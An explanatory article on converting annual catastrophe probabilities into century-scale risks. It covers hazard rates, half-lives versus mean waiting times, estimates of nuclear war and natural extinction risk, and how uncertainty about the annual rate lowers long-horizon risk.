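# Converting annual catastrophe risk to century-scale risk with a constant hazard rate

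## How to convert an annual risk to a century risk and back

Estimates of catastrophic risk can be hard to compare because they cover different periods. For example, one researcher may give the chance of a nuclear war in the next year, and another the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years. The usual way to convert them to the same period starts from the annual probability, p, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The cumulative probability, P, which is the chance that it happens at least once within n years, is then P = 1 − (1 − p)^n. Solving this equation for p converts a century risk into an annual one.

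The same conversion applies to ordinary risks. A house on land with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage, according to the US Geological Survey's public explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. A probability of nuclear war is meaningless without a time period. In a 2012 course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Stanford engineer Martin Hellman told students that people keep asking for the probability of a nuclear war when they should ask for the probability each year.

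### From one year to many

The easiest way to convert between annual and century risk is to use the survival probability, the chance that the catastrophe has not happened by a given date. Survival and cumulative probability add up to 100%, so subtracting one from 100% gives the other.

Take an annual probability of 2%. The chance of getting through the first year is 98%. For a world that got through the first year, the chance of getting through the second is again 98%, so the chance of getting through both is 98% of 98%, or 96.04%. After n years it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

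P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Adding 2% and 2% would give 4% for the two years instead of 3.96%, because addition counts the overlap, 2% of 2%, twice. The years don't need to be independent for the multiplication to work, because each year's figure is already conditional on survival up to that year. The formula does need p to be the same every year, since otherwise the n factors would differ and could not be written as a single power.

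| Annual probability | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 87% |

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied the same mathematics to AI agents that may fail at any minute of a long task, and derived the rule that doubling the duration squares the chance of success. The same rule applies to survival. In the bottom row of the table, survival is 36.4% at 50 years and 13% (0.364 squared) at 100 years.

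### From a century back to a year

To go the other way, take the chance of surviving the whole period, find its nth root, and subtract the result from one:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The chance of survival is then five in six. Its hundredth root is 0.99818, so the annual probability of catastrophe is about 0.18%, or one in 550. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that his estimates are meant to show only the right order of magnitude, so more decimal places would be false precision.

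The same method converts risks between periods of any length. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) applies it to forecasts from a tournament in which generalist forecasters and subject experts debated long-run dangers. The experts' median forecast was a 1.22% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030. Counting seven years from 2023, Clancy took the seventh root of 98.78%, the chance of avoiding such an event over the whole period. This gives a 99.82% chance of avoiding it each year, or an annual risk of 0.18%. More generally, if p is the risk over T months, the risk over t months is 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T). *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries* (Teplitzky, Schwendicke and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to put studies of children's tooth decay with different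 follow-up times on one scale.

### The continuous version

The formula works in whole years, but a war can start on any day. For continuous time, statisticians use the hazard rate, λ, which is the risk per unit of time at a particular moment, given that the catastrophe has not yet happened. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards agency's engineering handbook, compares a hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which applies at one instant and can change at the next. The hazard rate is also called the "failure rate" in engineering, the "force of mortality" in actuarial science and the "incidence rate" in epidemiology (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026, *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*).

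Suppose λ stays constant. Cut each year into m equal slices, each with a risk of λ/m. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − λ/m)^(mn), and as the slices get thinner this approaches e^(−λn), where e is the constant 2.718. So

P = 1 − e^(−λn)

Over a single year this must agree with p, so e^(−λ) = 1 − p and λ = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. An annual probability of 2% corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.0202 a year. For small risks the two numbers are so close that people use them interchangeably, with little error. NIST gives an example in which a hazard rate of 0.01 over 100 units of time produces a probability of 63.2%, while an annual probability of 1% over 100 years produces 63.4%. The gap widens at higher risks. An annual probability of 50% corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.69, and a hazard rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

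Hazard rates are convenient because they can be added. The product λn is the cumulative hazard, H, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, and P = 1 − e^(−H). The combined hazard rate of two independent dangers is the sum of their separate rates. Hazard rates also make it easy to change the period, which is why Shaffer and Voicu use them to study the risk that hackers exploit a software flaw. The scores they start from cover 30 days. Scaling a score of 0.9 in proportion to 365 days would give a probability of 1,095%. Converting it to a daily hazard rate, and then to a probability over 365 days, keeps the result below 100%.

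### When multiplying is good enough

Many people skip the formula and multiply the annual risk p by the number of years n, which is fine when the total is small. For an annual risk of 0.1% over a century, multiplication gives 10% and the formula gives 9.5%. No estimate of the risk of nuclear war is precise enough for that half-point difference to matter. Hellman's handout uses multiplication for this same case.

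Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years always overstates the risk over more than one year. The excess, as a share of the true figure, is roughly half the product. When the product is 10%, the answer is about 5% too high. For the house on the flood plain, multiplying gives 30% instead of 26%, which is about 15% too high. At 1% a year over a century, the product is 100%, a certainty, but the right answer is 63%. Hellman gives this example as a warning in a footnote. At 2% a year, the product is 200%. It is sensible to multiply when the product is under about 10% and to use the formula when it is higher.

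The 200% figure correctly represents an average of two events per century if the events can recur, as floods do, but it is not the probability of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

Dividing a century risk by 100 understates the annual risk. The error is small for a century risk of one in six, which gives 0.17% a year instead of 0.18%, but an 87% century risk gives 0.87% a year instead of 2%.

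### What to settle before converting

The serious mistakes come from misidentifying what a number describes, since the arithmetic works on any number. Hydrologists define their 1% flood by a threshold, a streamflow that the river equals or exceeds in one year out of a hundred on average. Catastrophe estimates often lack such a threshold, and the severity of the event can change the answer a thousandfold. *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, a guide for people choosing careers, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50% and the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01%. The equivalent annual risks are 0.22–0.69% for war and one in a million for existential catastrophe. To get a century risk of extinction from an annual risk of war, one first multiplies the annual risk by the chance that a war would lead to extinction, then applies the formula.

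The annual rate also depends on whether the estimate covers "the next hundred years" or "this century", because there are only 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. A total risk of one in six is equivalent to 0.25% a year over 74 years, which is over a third more than the 0.18% a year over a hundred years.

Yearly figures also differ in whether they are conditional on survival so far, which is easy to overlook. The p in the formula is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. A forecaster might instead mean the chance, seen from today, that the first catastrophe happens in that year. With a steady 2% annual probability of war, the chance that the first war happens in year 50 is only 0.74%, because the world must first get through 49 years without one. Figures of this second kind already account for survival, so they should be added to get the century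 risk.

When forecasts share a starting date, the longer one includes the years covered by the shorter one. The experts in Clancy's tournament gave an 8% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050, which includes the risk up to 2030. To isolate the later years, Clancy divided the chance of reaching 2050 without such a pandemic, 92%, by the chance of reaching 2030 without one, 98.78%. This gives a 93.1% chance of avoiding one over the twenty years between, or a risk of about 0.35% a year.

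### David Gross's 35 years

In 2026, David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, used this kind of calculation to warn audiences about nuclear war. He told Live Science's Tia Ghose, in *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, that estimates made after the Cold War had put the risk at 1% a year and that 2% now seemed more likely. At 2%, he said, the "expected lifetime" is about 35 years. An editor's note defines this phrase as the average time until a nuclear war.

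That note is wrong, though the mistake is easy to make because "expected" means "average" in statistics. The chance of having avoided war falls to one half after about 35 years. Setting 0.98^n equal to 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, which is 34.3 years. This is the half-life, the term physicists use for the time in which half of a radioactive sample decays.

The mean waiting time is about 50 years. In a large group of worlds that each run until their first nuclear war, every year a world lives through carries a one-in-fifty chance of war, so there is about one war for every fifty years lived. Each world has exactly one war, so the worlds last about 50 years on average. The mean is longer than the half-life because a few worlds last a very long time, which raises the mean without changing the half-life. About 13% go a full century without war, and nearly 2% go two centuries.

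Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), a press release from a gathering of laureates in July, quotes Gross on a "half-life of civilization" of 34 years and correctly ties it to a probability of one half. But in Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a 'theory of everything'* (2026), Gross gave a child's "mean lifetime" as 67 years at an annual risk of 1% and 35 at 2%. Those figures are close to the half-lives, which are 69 and 34 years, while the mean waiting times are 100 and 50 years. They also don't match a mean lifetime that allows for death from other causes. A child who would otherwise live to exactly 80, and whom a nuclear war would certainly kill, has a mean lifetime of about 55 years at 1% and 40 at 2%.

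In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman uses the mean, converting an annual risk of 0.1% to an expected time of roughly 1,000 years before civilization's destruction. The half-life at that rate is about 690 years. Either measure is legitimate, but a reader who compares one author's half-life with another's mean will think the two disagree more than they do.

Neither number is a deadline. NDTV reported Gross as saying that humanity could face catastrophe "within roughly 35 years", which leaves out the 50% chance that it will not. Ord notes that a half-life can be counted from any moment, so a world that reached year 34 without a war would, if the annual risk were still 2%, have a 50% chance of war in the next 34 years.

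Gross also told Ghose that the chances of living another 50 years are "very small". A 2% annual risk of nuclear war does not by itself support that, because the chance of avoiding war for 50 years would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. For that chance to fall to 5%, which most people would call very small, the annual risk would have to be about 5.8%, nearly three times Gross's figure.

The 2% is the annual risk of a nuclear war, but some accounts treat it as a risk of human extinction. In a March lecture in Erlangen, the result became the "half-life of humanity", which Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* explains as a 50% chance that humans will be extinct in a little more than three decades. That follows only if every nuclear war kills everyone. If, purely for illustration, one war in ten did, the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war would be 0.2%, the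 century risk 18%, and the half-life about 350 years.

Gross called the 2% "a crude estimate" and said that the danger had grown since the 1990s. The formula accounts for neither the uncertainty nor the change in risk, because it treats the annual rate as known and constant for all 100 years.

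## Where the annual figure comes from in estimates of nuclear war and natural extinction

Hydrologists can estimate the annual rate of floods by counting them, but there has been only one nuclear war, the Second World War. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) note in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that one war in 72 years of nuclear weapons would give an annual rate of one in 72. They reject that figure, partly because the United States was the only country with the bomb in 1945 and had no nuclear retaliation to fear. No nuclear war has occurred since a second country acquired the bomb.

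Hellman gets around this by also counting near misses. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates the method with the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000 and so looked like the safest airliner in service. But its tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower jets, and more than a tenth of those failures pierced a fuel tank. That July, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Engineers could have estimated the probabilities of the first two steps beforehand from the Concorde's own history, and those of the other two from fires on other aircraft.

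### Multiplying the steps to war

Hellman published a first estimate for nuclear war in 2008, after finding no earlier study of how often deterrence, the threat of retaliation that is supposed to prevent an attack, would fail. It covers only one path to a full-scale war, a crisis over Cuba. In his later handout for Stanford University students, Hellman explained the four steps:

| Step | Estimate | Annual probability up to this step |
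|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could trigger a Cuban crisis | 3 times in 50 years | 6% |
| A crisis follows | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

Each probability is conditional on the previous step, so Hellman can multiply them. The result is between 2% and 39% over a century. He calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start, but it is a lower bound only if the four estimates are about right.

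The three triggers were the American missiles in Turkey, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues object that three is a small sample and that slightly different luck might have produced one trigger or five. Their objection matters less than it seems because the number of triggers cancels out. Five triggers and one crisis would give 5/50 × 1/5, which is still one crisis in 50 years.

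The estimate's weak point is that it rests on only one crisis. With one event in 50 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from one crisis every 9 years to one every 2,000 years. The range in Hellman's handout is only one every 25 to 100 years. In later work he dropped the triggers and estimated the rate of crises directly, since fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

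The last two steps have never happened, so Hellman had to rely on judgement, starting with the views of people who took part in the 1962 crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because the Americans did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility that the Soviets had battlefield nuclear weapons on the island, as they did. Using Bundy's 1% in the third step would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002% a year. But Kennedy may have meant full-scale nuclear war, in which case the fourth step is unnecessary and the range rises to 0.2–1% a year. Hellman kept the fourth step to avoid looking alarmist.

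### Ruling out figures that are too high or too low

By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler argument. In *An existential discussion* (2021), a debate with the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, Hellman starts with two absurd values for the risk of nuclear war and then narrows the range from both ends. A risk of 1% a day would make war almost certain within a year, and a risk of one in a million a year would mean that deterrence could work for about a million years.

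Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, estimates the annual risk of nuclear war to the nearest power of ten. He rules out 10% a year because the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would then be less than one in 500. He also rules out 0.1%, since a mean waiting time of about 1,000 years seems too long to him. That leaves 1%, which stands for anything from roughly 0.3% to 3%.

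The upper limit is well supported, but the lower one depends on the same guess as the 2008 estimate. If a crisis like that of 1962 happens once every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in a thousand years, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. If each crisis had a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would be 79%. With Bundy's 1%, it would be only 14%, and 0.1% a year no longer looks too low. Hellman reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally polled agree with both limits, but they have no better evidence about the lower one than he does.

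The annual risk of nuclear war could be 0.2% even if 0.1% is too low. One crisis like that of 1962 every 66 years, each with a 10% chance of nuclear war, gives 0.15% a year. To reach 1% from such crises alone, two in three would have to end in nuclear war. Hellman also expects about a hundred lesser crises per thousand years, on the scale of the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. To bring the total to 1%, each of those would need about an 8.5% chance of leading to nuclear war, nearly as high as the 10% for a repeat of 1962. These inputs fit an annual risk of a few tenths of a percent better than they fit 1%.

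Accidents could explain some of the gap. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled the risk that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its missiles. They combined the frequency of false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1983 with estimates of how often an alarm would reach the country's leaders and how often the leaders would respond by launching. Their median estimate was 0.9% a year, close to Hellman's 1%, but the 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7%. No leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so the estimate of how often leaders would launch rests on a statistical assumption, and they advise readers to give the ranges more weight than any single value.

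Hellman needs only a rough annual figure to decide whether the risk is acceptable, because he considers even 0.1% a year unacceptable. At 1% a year, a child with a life expectancy of 85 years has a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war. A rough figure is less useful for estimating the risk over a century, because Hellman's range of 0.3% to 3% a year becomes 26% to 95%.

### How little 60 peaceful years can settle

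The table shows the century risk and the probability of 60 years without nuclear war at different annual rates.

| Annual probability | Chance of 60 years without war | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 9.5% |
| 0.3% | 84% | 26% |
| 1% | 55% | 63% |
| 3% | 16% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

Sixty years without a nuclear war is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%, but it barely distinguishes 0.1% from 1%. That record is only 1.7 times as probable at 0.1% as at 1%, although the risk over a century is more than six times as high at 1%. By the usual statistical standard, which rejects a rate if the observed record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at that rate, sixty years is enough to rule out only rates above about 5% a year. Ruling out 1% would take about 300 years without a nuclear war.

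The historical record may also make the risk look lower than it was. Baum and colleagues point out that if a large enough nuclear war had happened, most people alive today would not be here to discuss it. Anyone who looks back will therefore tend to find a past without one, even if the danger was high. This distortion is serious only for wars that would leave almost nobody to look back. After a war that killed a billion people, billions of survivors would still know that it had happened.

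### Hellman's defence of a constant rate

Hellman applies the same annual figure to every future year, although he knows that the risk has varied widely. He estimates that the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the nuclear risk in the 66 years from 1955, though it was only 0.13% of that time. The hazard rate in that month would have been at least about 80 times the average. He argues that nobody can tell when the next such month will come, so there is no reason to give one future year a higher figure than another.

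The conversion still works when the hazard is uneven, as long as the annual figure is the correct average over the whole period. The cumulative probability depends only on the cumulative hazard, so one very dangerous month and decades of calm give the same result as an even spread with the same total.

Suppose that crises arrive at random, at a steady average rate of c per year, and that each leads to nuclear war with chance q. Over n years there will be cn crises on average. If one crosses out the crises that end peacefully, the ones that remain also arrive at random, at an average rate of cq. The chance of at least one war is then

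P = 1 − e^(−cqn)

This is the formula for a constant hazard rate of cq. Barrett and colleagues use the same mathematics for false alarms. If a crisis occurs once every 50 years on average and each has a 30% chance of leading to war, cq is 0.6% a year and the century risk is 45%. People living through that century would see long periods of very little danger, broken by perhaps two crises. But someone at the start of the century, who doesn't know when the crises will come, can use 0.6% for every year and get the right century risk.

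The calculation assumes that one crisis does not make another more likely, but the Cuban Missile Crisis appears to be a counterexample. In 1961 the United States backed a failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and Hellman argues that this was part of the reason the Soviet Union offered Cuba nuclear weapons and Castro accepted them. If the crises in the example came in close pairs, with one pair per century on average, the century risk would be 40% instead of 45%, because a war in the first crisis makes the second irrelevant. However, the months after the first crisis would be far more dangerous than 0.6% a year implies. Barrett and colleagues take the chance of a crisis as given, so they cannot use their model to test how often one crisis leads to another.

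A change in the average annual risk causes a larger error. In *Reflections*, a chapter in the same book as Hellman's, Scouras objects to compounding an annual risk over many years because this assumes that the risk will never decline. He distrusts any projection of nuclear risk beyond about a decade. His objection carries extra weight because Hellman says Scouras persuaded him that an order-of-magnitude estimate was the right place to start. If the annual risk began at 1% and halved every 25 years, the century risk would be about 29%, less than half the 63% from a constant rate.

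Treaties and smaller arsenals might bring such a decline. The number of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,700 in 2022, but Hellman doubts that smaller numbers alone make the world safe. The risk could also rise, and Scouras describes growing dangers from Russia, China and North Korea. Scouras's objection is a good reason to distrust a century figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is too high. Hellman partly agrees with it. In the debate with Cerf, he says that his estimate is for the next year and can reasonably be extended to the next several decades, which is less than a century.

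Hellman's defence also fails when people know that the current year is unusual. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, written after Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman (2022) raised his estimate from 1% a year to about 1% a month for as long as the war lasted. He did so partly because American intelligence had helped Ukraine to sink the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet, and partly because William Perry, a former US defence secretary, thought the use of a nuclear weapon was more likely than in 1962.

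A risk of 1% a month is about 11% a year, which is above the limit Hellman set for the long-run average. The two figures are compatible because the monthly risk describes a dangerous period, while Hellman's limit applies to an average over decades. Carrying 1% a month forward for a century would make nuclear war practically certain, but that assumes the emergency lasts the whole hundred years. Two years at 1% a month followed by 98 years at 1% a year would give a century risk of 71%.

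### Natural extinction

A constant rate is much easier to defend for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant hazard rate and relies only on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. It identifies rates so high that our species would have been very unlikely to survive that long.

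At an annual risk of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long is only about one in a million, so the authors conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 the chance is one in ten, which makes a lower rate likely but not certain. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the annual risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to one in 870,000. Over a century, these three upper bounds are about 0.7%, 0.11% and 0.011%, and the true risk could be far below them.

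Most of the objections to Hellman's constant rate do not apply to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound on natural extinction risk. Fossils from many groups of animals suggest that a species' risk of extinction stays roughly constant over time. Even if the natural risk to humans has varied, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. The bound also holds if technology has since made people safer, because it fails only if the risk has risen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also have a longer record, using 2,000 centuries of survival to estimate the risk in the next century, while Hellman uses about 60 years to estimate the risk over the next 85 or 100.

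Survivorship bias is a more serious concern here, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. Science may take so long to develop that any species able to study its past would find a long record of survival, even if it had survived only by luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long a species takes to develop that ability. When the ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the bounds on extinction risk rise by less than a factor of two. The increase is small because, if the risk were high, the few species that developed science before dying out would mostly have done so early and would see a short record.

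The bounds fail only if science almost never develops early. In the extreme case, where it always takes close to 200,000 years, the human record contains almost no information about the risk. The authors find that implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also found the bounds consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of earlier human species, where the survivor problem is weaker.

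The bounds exclude human-made dangers. Nearly all of humanity's 200,000 years passed without them, so surviving that long is no evidence that people can survive nuclear weapons. The bounds still give some guidance on risks that are partly natural, such as a new disease that spreads by air travel. Anyone who claims that a natural disease now has more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year would have to believe that modern conditions have made the danger at least 14 times worse.

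Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to show how far a human-made risk could exceed these limits. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, Kennedy's odds of nuclear war would put the risk of extinction in 1962 at no less than one in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious limit on the annual natural risk.

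## What to do when the annual rate is uncertain

Hellman's 1% a year is a best guess within a range of about 0.3% to 3%, but the conversion formula treats it as a known rate. An urn of 1,000 balls illustrates the difference. Each year someone draws a ball and puts it back, and a red ball means catastrophe. If ten balls are red, the annual probability is known to be 1%, and the formula correctly gives a century risk of 63%.

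Now suppose a coin toss before the first draw decided whether the urn would hold one red ball or nineteen, and nobody saw the result. The risk in the first year is still 1%, the average of 0.1% and 1.9%, but the risk over a century is only about 47%.

Nobody knows the annual probability of nuclear war. In March 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, eight forecasters with strong records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. Their estimates ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion.

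### Two possible rates

The 47% comes from calculating the chance of survival separately for each urn. The credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability, starts at 50% for each rate.

| | 0.1% a year | 1.9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Credence at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of surviving a century | 90.5% | 14.7% |
| Credence after a century without catastrophe | 86% | 14% |

The average of 90.5% and 14.7% is 52.6%, so the century risk is 47.4%.

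The last row follows from Bayes' rule. Out of 1,000 worlds at each rate, about 905 of the safer ones and 147 of the more dangerous ones survive the century. The safer worlds make up 86% of the survivors, so anyone in a surviving world should have 86% credence in the lower rate. Their mean rate is then 0.86 × 0.1% + 0.14 × 1.9%, or about 0.35% a year. The survivors have learned that their urn is probably the one with a single red ball, but the urn is as dangerous as it was at the start.

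The 1% figure is right for the first year but not for the whole century. The risk in the hundredth year only matters if the world has survived the first 99, and in that case the rate is probably the low one.

### Average the survival probabilities, not the rates

The general rule is to work out the chance of survival at each possible rate and then average those chances, weighted by credence. Averaging the rates first gives a risk that is too high. If E stands for the weighted average,

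E[(1 − p)^n] ≥ (1 − E[p])^n

The left side is the correct chance of survival, and the right side is the chance the formula gives when applied to the mean rate. The two are equal over a single year, or when the rate is known.

The inequality, known as Jensen's inequality, holds because survival is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph is steep at low rates and flattens at high ones. At a known annual rate of 1%, the chance of surviving a century is 36.6%. Lowering the rate by 0.9 percentage points, to 0.1%, raises survival by 54 points, while raising the rate by the same amount lowers survival by only 22 points. An even chance of either change therefore raises average survival above 36.6%.

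The correction applies only if the unknown rate stays the same from year to year. If a new coin toss chose the urn every year, each year's risk would be 1% whatever had happened before, and the century risk would be 63% again. For nuclear war, uncertainty about which years will bring a crisis mostly averages out in this way. Uncertainty about how likely a crisis is to end in war carries over from year to year, because if deterrence is weaker than people think, it is probably weaker in every crisis.

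The largest corrections come from dangers that may not exist. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, gives the example of superintelligent AI, which may be impossible to build. Suppose that a danger has a 10% chance of being real and, if it is real, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The mean rate is 1% a year, which the formula would convert to 63% over a century. The right answer is 10%, and it does not rise above that over longer periods, because there is a 90% chance that the danger is not real.

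### A smooth range of rates

Real uncertainty covers a range of rates, and statisticians often describe it with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for beliefs about an unknown probability. Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1% and puts 90% of the credence between about 0.05% and 3%. Its density at each rate p is 99(1 − p)^98. Multiplying that by the survival probability, (1 − p)^n, and integrating over all values of p gives a simple result:

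chance of surviving n years = 99/(99 + n)

The probability of avoiding catastrophe for a century is 99/199, so the risk is about 50%. The probability of having avoided catastrophe falls to 50% after 99 years, compared with 69 years at a known annual rate of 1%. After a century without catastrophe, the mean estimate of the annual rate falls to 0.5%.

Beta(1, 99) carries about as much information as a hundred-year record with one catastrophe in it. Ten catastrophes in a thousand years would also suggest a rate of 1% a year, but with much less uncertainty. Beta(10, 990), which represents that longer record, gives a century risk of 62%, almost the same as the 63% for a known rate of 1%. A hydrologist with a very long record of floods can therefore use the ordinary formula, but someone estimating the risk of nuclear war has no such record and should account for the uncertainty in the rate.

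David Johnston made this argument in *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was responding to an article and a tweet that had converted expert estimates of around 1% a year into a risk of more than 50% over a century. Someone certain that a coin is fair will still put the chance of heads at 50% after a million heads in a row, but a forecaster who puts nuclear war at 1% a year would probably lower the figure after 50 years of peace, because they were never certain of it.

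Johnston recommended an "exchangeable" model, in which the probability of a sequence of peaceful years and war years doesn't depend on their order. In practice this means averaging over the possible values of a fixed but unknown rate, as in the urn example. To make the effect easy to see, Johnston started with a deliberately high estimate of 5% a year. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is 0.6% if the rate is fixed at 5%, and 17% if the forecaster revises it as peaceful years go by. Beta(1, 19), which also has a mean of 5%, gives nearly the same answer, 16%. With what Johnston considered more realistic inputs, the risk of nuclear war within a century was 76% at a fixed rate (about 1.4% a year) and 57% at a revisable one.

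A reader commented that the expected lifetime of civilisation would also be longer, possibly much longer. In the urn example, the mean waiting time is 526 years (the average of 1,000 years at the lower rate and 53 at the higher one), compared with 100 years at a known 1%. Johnston replied that an exchangeable model would be unsuitable over long timescales because the underlying risk changes. This is a serious limitation, because fifty years of peace are good evidence about the next fifty only if the danger stays much the same, and a new weapon or rivalry could change it.

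### The error grows with the horizon

Over two years, the mean rate and the correct average differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point in the urn example. Over thousands of years, the difference can be large enough to change the conclusion. The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, gave less weight to the distant future because humanity might not survive to see it, and assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. Rendall points out that this rate implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which is about as long as people have been farming. Rendall finds the century figure plausible and the 10,000-year figure far too low.

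The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. The table shows the case of someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible. The mean of the two rates is 0.055%.

| Years | Survival at a known 0.1% | Survival at a known 0.055% | Survival with equal credence in 0.1% and 0.01% | Constant annual rate that would match the equal-credence figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 0.054% |
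| 1,000 | 36.8% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 0.045% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.4% | 18.4% | 0.017% |

Using the mean rate makes almost no difference over a century, but over 10,000 years it understates the chance of survival by a factor of about 45. The 18.4% chance of surviving 10,000 years is almost exactly half the 36.8% chance at Ng's rate, because the chance at Stern's rate is close to zero.

Economists know this effect from the study of interest rates. At a constant interest rate r, a dollar received in t years is worth e^(−rt) today, the same formula as the chance of surviving t years at a constant hazard rate r. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) assumed that nobody knows which interest rate will apply and averaged the dollar's value today over the possible rates. The effective rate, which is the proportional rate at which this average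 shrinks at time t, is a weighted average of the possible rates, with each rate weighted by its original probability times e^(−rt). As t grows, the weight on any higher rate shrinks towards zero relative to the weight on the lowest, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest rate.

When applied to survival, Weitzman's weights are the credences that Bayes' rule gives after t years without catastrophe. In the example with Stern's and Ng's rates, the weight on 0.1% falls to about 1/8,000 of the weight on 0.01% after 10,000 years.

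Economists disputed Weitzman's averaging step. Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that averaging an investment's future values, instead of its present values, makes the effective rate rise towards the highest possible rate. This dispute does not affect the calculation of survival probability, because the overall probability of an event is always the weighted average of its probabilities in the different cases.

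But the requirement that the rate persists does carry over. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper using two centuries of American interest rates, derives the lower long-run rate for rates that are uncertain and highly correlated over time. Weitzman also accepts that if rates eventually drift back to a known average, the result can hold for centuries but fail over millennia. Britain and France nonetheless use discount rates that decline over time, as Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) note in *Declining Discount Rates*.

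An estimate of extinction risk over 10,000 years therefore depends mainly on how much credence one gives to very low annual rates. Lowering the credence in Ng's rate from 50% to 10% would reduce the chance of surviving 10,000 years from 18.4% to 3.7%, but the chance of surviving a century would fall only from 94.7% to 91.3%.

### From an uncertain century risk back to a year

Converting the urn's century risk back to an annual risk gives 0.64%, not the original 1%, because the hundredth root of the 52.6% chance of surviving the century is 0.9936. A constant rate of 0.64% a year gives the correct risk over a hundred years, but it understates the risk over shorter periods and overstates it over longer ones. The risk in the first year is 1%. Over ten years the correct risk is 9.2%, but 0.64% a year gives 6.2%. Over a thousand years the correct chance of survival is 18%, but 0.64% a year gives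 0.16%.

Readers cannot tell from a century estimate alone how uncertain the forecaster was about the annual rate. A 47% risk over the century could come from a known annual rate of 0.64%, from the two urns with their mean of 1%, or from a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.89%. When a reader asked how to recover the annual figure from someone else's long-run forecast, Johnston was not sure there was a good way. It is better to ask the forecaster for the risk next year as well.

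### A procedure for uncertain rates

1. Write down several annual rates that cover the plausible range, and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
2. Calculate the chance of survival over the whole period at each rate, using (1 − p)^n.
3. Multiply each chance by its weight, add up the results, and subtract the total from 100%.

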